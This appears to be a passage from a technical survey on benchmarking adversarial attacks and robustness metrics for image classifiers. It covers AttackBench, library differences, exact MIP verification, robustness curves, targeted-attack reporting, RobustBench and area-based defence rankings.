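The benchmark counts each attack's passes by wrapping the network in extra code. Once an attack reaches the limit of 2,000 passes per image, this code returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can't make progress but doesn't crash. A fixed-budget attack has to divide its passes among ten trial budgets. The benchmark doubles or halves the budget until it has one that succeeds and one that fails, then narrows the range between them.

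The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found during the attack, even if the attack returns a different one. This makes the comparison fairer, but someone who runs the same library without the wrapper may get worse results than the library's score suggests.

For each image, the reference is the smallest distance found by any attack. An attack's score on one network is

(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

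Here ρ(0) is accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which, according to the reference distances, no image is still classified correctly. A is the area under the attack's robustness curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the reference. Scionis and colleagues give this version of the formula. The original paper prints ρ(ε₀) where it should have ρ(0).

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and their reference distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ε₀ = 4. The attack being scored finds distances of 1, 3, 4 and 6. The area under a robustness curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀:

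- A = (1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3
- A* = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5
- score = (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) = 67%

One very robust image can change the score sharply. If the fourth image's distances were 40 and 60 instead of 4 and 6, the attack's distance would still be 50% too large on that image, and its results on the other three would be the same. But its score would rise to 98%, because errors of one unit barely lower the score when ε₀ is 40. Scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare, and an attack can score high despite errors at small budgets.

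These attacks had the highest average scores:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library affects PGD as well as Carlini–Wagner. In ℓ∞, five libraries' versions of PGD had these scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks:

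| Library | No defence | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Obscured gradients | Adversarial training with augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 |
| TorchAttacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 97.9 |
| ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 96.8 |

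On the undefended network, all five versions changed every label and used about 2,000 passes, so the 19.5-point gap can't be seen in the success rate or the computation. ART's version was the weakest on that network but the strongest on the one that obscures its gradients. The differences between versions may come from default settings as well as mistakes.

Other attacks vary even more between libraries. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start. In ℓ2, on the network with confidence-calibrated training, Foolbox's version of BIM scored 95.0 and ART's scored 0.7.

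Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to specific choices. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9 in its original version and about 26 in ART. ART's version used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying small budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1 with cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version scored 97.0 with DLR loss.

They also found faults that made programs crash. Those are easy to notice, but a silent fault can make a network look robust. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes per image on the undefended network, and its success rate was 5.2%. It can't have done any gradient search, so the 5.2% were presumably images the network already misclassified. By the formula its score should be zero, but the published score is 66. The published scores are therefore unreliable for attacks that rarely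 succeed, and a tester should check the success rate and pass counts before the score.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeat the main AttackBench results without new experiments. They name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently strong, and urge testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. They add the issue now matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

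### Comparing attacks with exact answers

On some networks, a solver can either find an adversarial example within the budget or prove that none exists. Reluplex does this, and so does the method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), which describes a ReLU network with linear constraints and a binary variable for each unit that might be on or off. Before solving, the method calculates the range of inputs each unit could receive within the budget. Units that are always on or always off across that range need no variable.

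They compared exact error rates with PGD's on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist a different ℓ∞ budget:

| Budget | Errors PGD found | Errors that exist | Missed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 |

PGD was most likely to miss an error when the smallest successful perturbation was almost as large as the budget.

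The largest network tested had 107,496 units, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. Size alone is a poor predictor of solving time, since two networks with the same 4,804 units took an average of 3.5 and 136 seconds per image. Perturbations within the budget could switch about 121 units per image on or off in the faster network, which had been trained to make proofs easier, compared with 546 in the slower one.

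Solvers can also find the exact minimum distance. Carlini and colleagues found that the ℓ∞ perturbations from their targeted attack were about 12% larger than the minimum on average. When the attack did badly on one target for an image, it often did badly on other targets for the same image. For one picture of a 9, the true minimum distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Taking random steps before the search didn't help much, but a small step towards the true solution led gradient descent to it.

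Their exact distances also confirmed that adversarial training had moved the decision boundary, not just made attacks fail. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both versions of the network, training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165.

A pool of attacks comes closer to the true minimum perturbation than a single attack. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks and random noise on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They compared its size with the exact ℓ∞ distance from Tjeng and colleagues' solver, on 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The pool's distances exceeded the exact ones by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings the averages were 4.7% and 2.0%, so extra computation made little difference.

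This supports using the best result from a pool as a reference, as AttackBench does, but only for similar networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were so small that even the best classified only 56% of unaltered images correctly, and none was designed to mask its gradients. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver couldn't prove the minimum. If attacks also do worse on those cases, the true gaps are larger. The whole comparison took about 45,000 core-hours, while the attacks with faster settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

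When finding the exact minimum distance takes too much computation, a tester can find upper and lower limits on it instead. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) gets the upper limit by running PGD at different budgets, since each success proves that an error exists within that budget. The lower limit comes from a certificate, which replaces the set of outputs the network can produce within a given distance with a larger set that is easier to analyse. If the larger set contains no error, the network makes none within that distance.

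The larger set can include errors that the network can't make, so the lower limit may be far below the true minimum distance. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true minimum. At that ratio, a network that is robust up to 0.1 would be certified only to a distance below 0.05.

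## Turning attack results into a robustness estimate

A minimum-perturbation attack gives the tester one distance per picture. Suppose a tester attacks two models, A and B, on the same ten pictures and records the smallest ℓ∞ change that caused an error, in brightness levels out of 255. These invented distances are the results:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
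| Model A | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 28 |

Both models mislabel picture 1 without any attack, so its distance is 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pictures whose distance is greater than ε. Seven of model A's distances are greater than 8, so its robust accuracy at 8 levels is 70%. Only one is greater than 12, so its robust accuracy at 12 levels is 10%. Repeating this for every budget gives the robustness curve, which starts at the accuracy on unaltered pictures and drops by 10 percentage points for each further picture whose distance the budget reaches.

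| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The curves meet at 9 levels and cross at 10. A tester who expects changes of up to 8 levels should prefer model A, and one who expects changes of up to 12 should prefer model B.

According to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), for any two separate sets of budgets, some dataset and pair of classifiers exist for which one classifier performs better at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Biggio and Roli give an example where the first budget is zero, in which one classifier is more accurate on ordinary inputs but loses accuracy faster under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing measurements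 at one budget with curves across budgets. A curve still depends on the norm, so a tester needs a separate one for each norm that matters.

### What a median hides

Models A and B have the same median distance, 9.5 levels, but their robust accuracies differ by 20 points at a budget of 8 and by 30 at a budget of 12. Cinà and colleagues complain that some papers report medians and others report success rates at one budget, which makes the papers' results hard to compare. If papers published the distance for every picture, readers could calculate either figure.

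The tester also has to say which pictures the figures cover. Model A mislabels picture 1 even without an attack, and leaving that picture out would raise the model's robust accuracy at 8 levels from 70% to 78%.

A failed attack produces no distance, so the tester should treat the distance as larger than any budget tested. The curve then levels off above zero. Suppose the attack had found no error for model B on pictures 9 and 10. Under this rule the median would stay at 9.5, but dropping the two pictures would lower it to 6.5 and make the attack look stronger than it was.

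### Why the curve is an upper bound

Each recorded distance is the size of a perturbation that fooled the model, so the true minimum can be smaller but not larger. If a stronger attack fooled model A on picture 4 with a change of 7 levels instead of 9, robust accuracy at 8 levels would fall from 70% to 60%. No further attack could raise the estimate, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve for these pictures.

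Estimating robust accuracy from a sample of pictures adds a different error, which can make the estimate too high or too low. With 1,000 random pictures and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

A tester who runs several attacks should keep the smallest distance for each picture. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on four out of ten pictures, with no overlap. Each alone leaves 60% robust accuracy, and together they leave 20%. Averaging the two results would give 60%, which ignores half of the known errors. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

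A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a measured 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 points. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Most networks in the ranking have only the upper bound from attacks.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to reject weak candidates early. The tester first attacks a new model with 4,000 passes per picture. If its curve is already below the 12,000-pass curve of an established model, more passes cannot reverse the result, because extra computation can only lower a curve. The test shows only that the new model would do worse under the same attacks. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that the new model is less robust at every budget, because the established model's true curve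 may also be lower than its measured one.

### What a targeted test must report

For a targeted attack, the same runs can support very different success rates. Take three pictures and a classifier with four labels, so each picture has three wrong labels. The invented distances are:

| Picture | Nearest wrong label | Second nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
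| 3 | 9 | 14 | 20 |

With a budget of 8, an attacker who accepts any error succeeds on two of the three pictures, or 67%. An attacker whose target is chosen at random succeeds in three of the nine cases, or 33%, and an attacker who needs the farthest label succeeds on none of the pictures.

A report should state how the tester chose the targets: at random, by the network's ranking of the wrong labels, by trying them all, or because a particular error would be harmful. It should also give the number of targets per picture, since the hardest of ten sampled labels may be much easier to reach than the hardest of 999.

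The average and hardest-target results measure different things, so a report should include both and define "worst case". Carlini and Wagner use the term for the label that is hardest to reach, but for a defender the worst label may be the harmful one that is easiest to reach. An average can hide that label, since an attack that always reaches one of nine targets and never reaches the other eight has an average success rate of 11%. When particular misclassifications are dangerous, the tester should report the results for them separately.

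The definition of success matters just as much. Scionis and colleagues count any error as a success in their targeted runs, so those results belong on an indiscriminate curve. Biggio and Roli plot the classifier's accuracy in the targeted tests on the iCub robot. Accuracy falls whenever the classifier misses the correct label, even if it picks a label the attacker did not want. To measure the attacker's control over the label, a tester should plot the share of attempts that produced the attacker's chosen label.

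### RobustBench and its fixed budgets

RobustBench measures indiscriminate robustness at one budget per leaderboard. Croce and colleagues chose budgets already common in the literature, which are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. They describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They also accept results from other attacks, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy known. These are the leading entries, with the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and ImageNet figures from the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain:

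| Leaderboard | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top-ranked model for ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, which was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, mislabels about 6% of test images without an attack and another 20% under attack.

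A fixed budget gives every developer the same test and produces one number that is easy to compare across years. To keep that number reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard.

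AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models admitted to RobustBench. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry is the leading network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first. A version of APGD with a stand-in derivative for MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse likewise appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 42.25%.

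The automatic warning for unreliable results did not flag either entry, but it did flag a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker transferred examples from a related model. RobustBench's column of best known results is therefore safer to rely on than its AutoAttack column.

### Measuring the whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues argued that a single budget is the wrong basis for ranking defences. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. They used 17 of the networks to design ensembles of minimum-perturbation attacks and held out the other 13 for testing.

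The ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue if the result is unclear. A tester can't control the number of passes this way with AutoAttack, because it depends on how many pictures are still classified correctly after the early stages.

To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. They then gave each curve the optimality score, which measures closeness to the best known distances. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out networks the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack, first by this score and then by robust accuracy at the standard budget:

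| Comparison | Passes | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | 4,000 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Whole curve | 8,000 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Whole curve | 12,000 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Standard budget | 4,000 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Standard budget | 8,000 | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| Standard budget | 12,000 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Over the whole curve, the 12,000-pass ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on most networks in every norm. The margins were often small because both methods came close to the best known distances. The ensembles and AutoAttack had average scores of 98.9 and 97.8 in ℓ1, 99.6 and 97.1 in ℓ2, and 99.6 and 99.2 in ℓ∞.

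This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues designed them to maximise the score it uses, and the best known distances came from their own pool of attacks, which did not include AutoAttack. The comparison at the standard budget favours AutoAttack, because the ensembles target the whole curve rather than that one budget.

The ℓ2 result is the strongest evidence for the new method, since the ensembles beat AutoAttack at its budget even with 4,000 passes. With 12,000 passes, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on the eight held-out CIFAR-10 networks and 2.9 points on the five ImageNet ones. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network with 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. RobustBench has no ℓ2 leaderboard for ImageNet, so the largest improvements don't affect its published rankings.

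In ℓ∞, AutoAttack led by an average of 0.2 points at the standard budget, or two images in 1,000, and its largest lead was 0.9 points. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 passes made the ensembles tie on only one more network, and the last 4,000 passes brought no further gain.

A tester who wants an ℓ∞ figure comparable with RobustBench's should therefore still run AutoAttack. Its results can also improve an ensemble's curve. If AutoAttack fools the classifier on an image at 8/255 and the smallest distance the ensemble found is larger, the tester can replace that distance with the size of AutoAttack's perturbation.

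### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks shifted by at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks shifted by at least two places.

A large change in rank can reflect a small difference in robust accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget, ten of the CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 71.1%, so a network could pass several others by gaining a few percentage points.

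Some reversals were much larger. At the standard ℓ2 budget, one CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. At larger budgets the second network had the higher robust accuracy, and the area under its whole curve was slightly larger.

Scionis and colleagues report only one ℓ∞ case in which they saw the order of two networks reverse beyond the standard budget, a pair of ImageNet networks. Their results imply another on CIFAR-10. The network with the largest area under its ℓ∞ curve was 1.3 points behind the runner-up at 8/255 and, according to RobustBench, was also less accurate without an attack, so its curve almost certainly overtakes the runner-up's at some larger budget.

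### Ranking defences by area

Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under defences' curves, which lets them rank the defences without choosing a budget. For each picture, they take the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieved. These distances define an imaginary best defence. A real defence's score, called the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve.

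In the invented example, the area (the average distance) is 8.6 for model A and 11.1 for model B. Dividing these by 12.3, the average of the larger distance for each picture, gives scores of 70% for model A and 90% for model B. But at a budget of 8, model A's robust accuracy is 20 points higher than model B's.

The score gives every budget equal weight, so the tester doesn't have to choose one, but it also counts budgets an attacker could never use. Model B gets the better score because the distances for pictures 8, 9 and 10 are so large. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show where on the curve a defence is strong, and they advise testers to consider which budgets matter for their application.

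The leading CIFAR-10 network was different in every norm:

| Norm | Leader's score | Norm used in the leader's training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% | ℓ0 |
| ℓ1 | 81.9% | ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | 82.0% | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.7% | ℓ∞ |

The network that ranked first in ℓ∞ ranked 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A developer who tests only in ℓ∞ could therefore choose a network that is relatively weak against changes to a few pixels. The ImageNet rankings were more consistent: the same three networks were in the top four in every norm.

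The scores depend on which defences are in the pool. If a third model resisted changes of up to 40 levels on picture 10, the imaginary best defence would improve, and the scores of models A and B would fall to 64% and 82%. Their order would stay the same, because both areas are divided by the same number. A score of 90% therefore means that a model is close to the best in this pool, which does not include RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader.

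The ranking can still change when a stronger attack shortens the distances for some defences more than for others. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was identical for ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, and in the other two it changed only slightly. This suggests that the smallest ensemble is often enough to rank similar networks, although all three ensembles could share an error.

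Hidden gradients could cause such an error, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. A defence that hides them could keep a high rank however many passes the tester adds, and the ensembles have no gradient-free attack, like AutoAttack's Square Attack, to expose it. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each picture, but the tester would need a common way to count queries and gradient passes.
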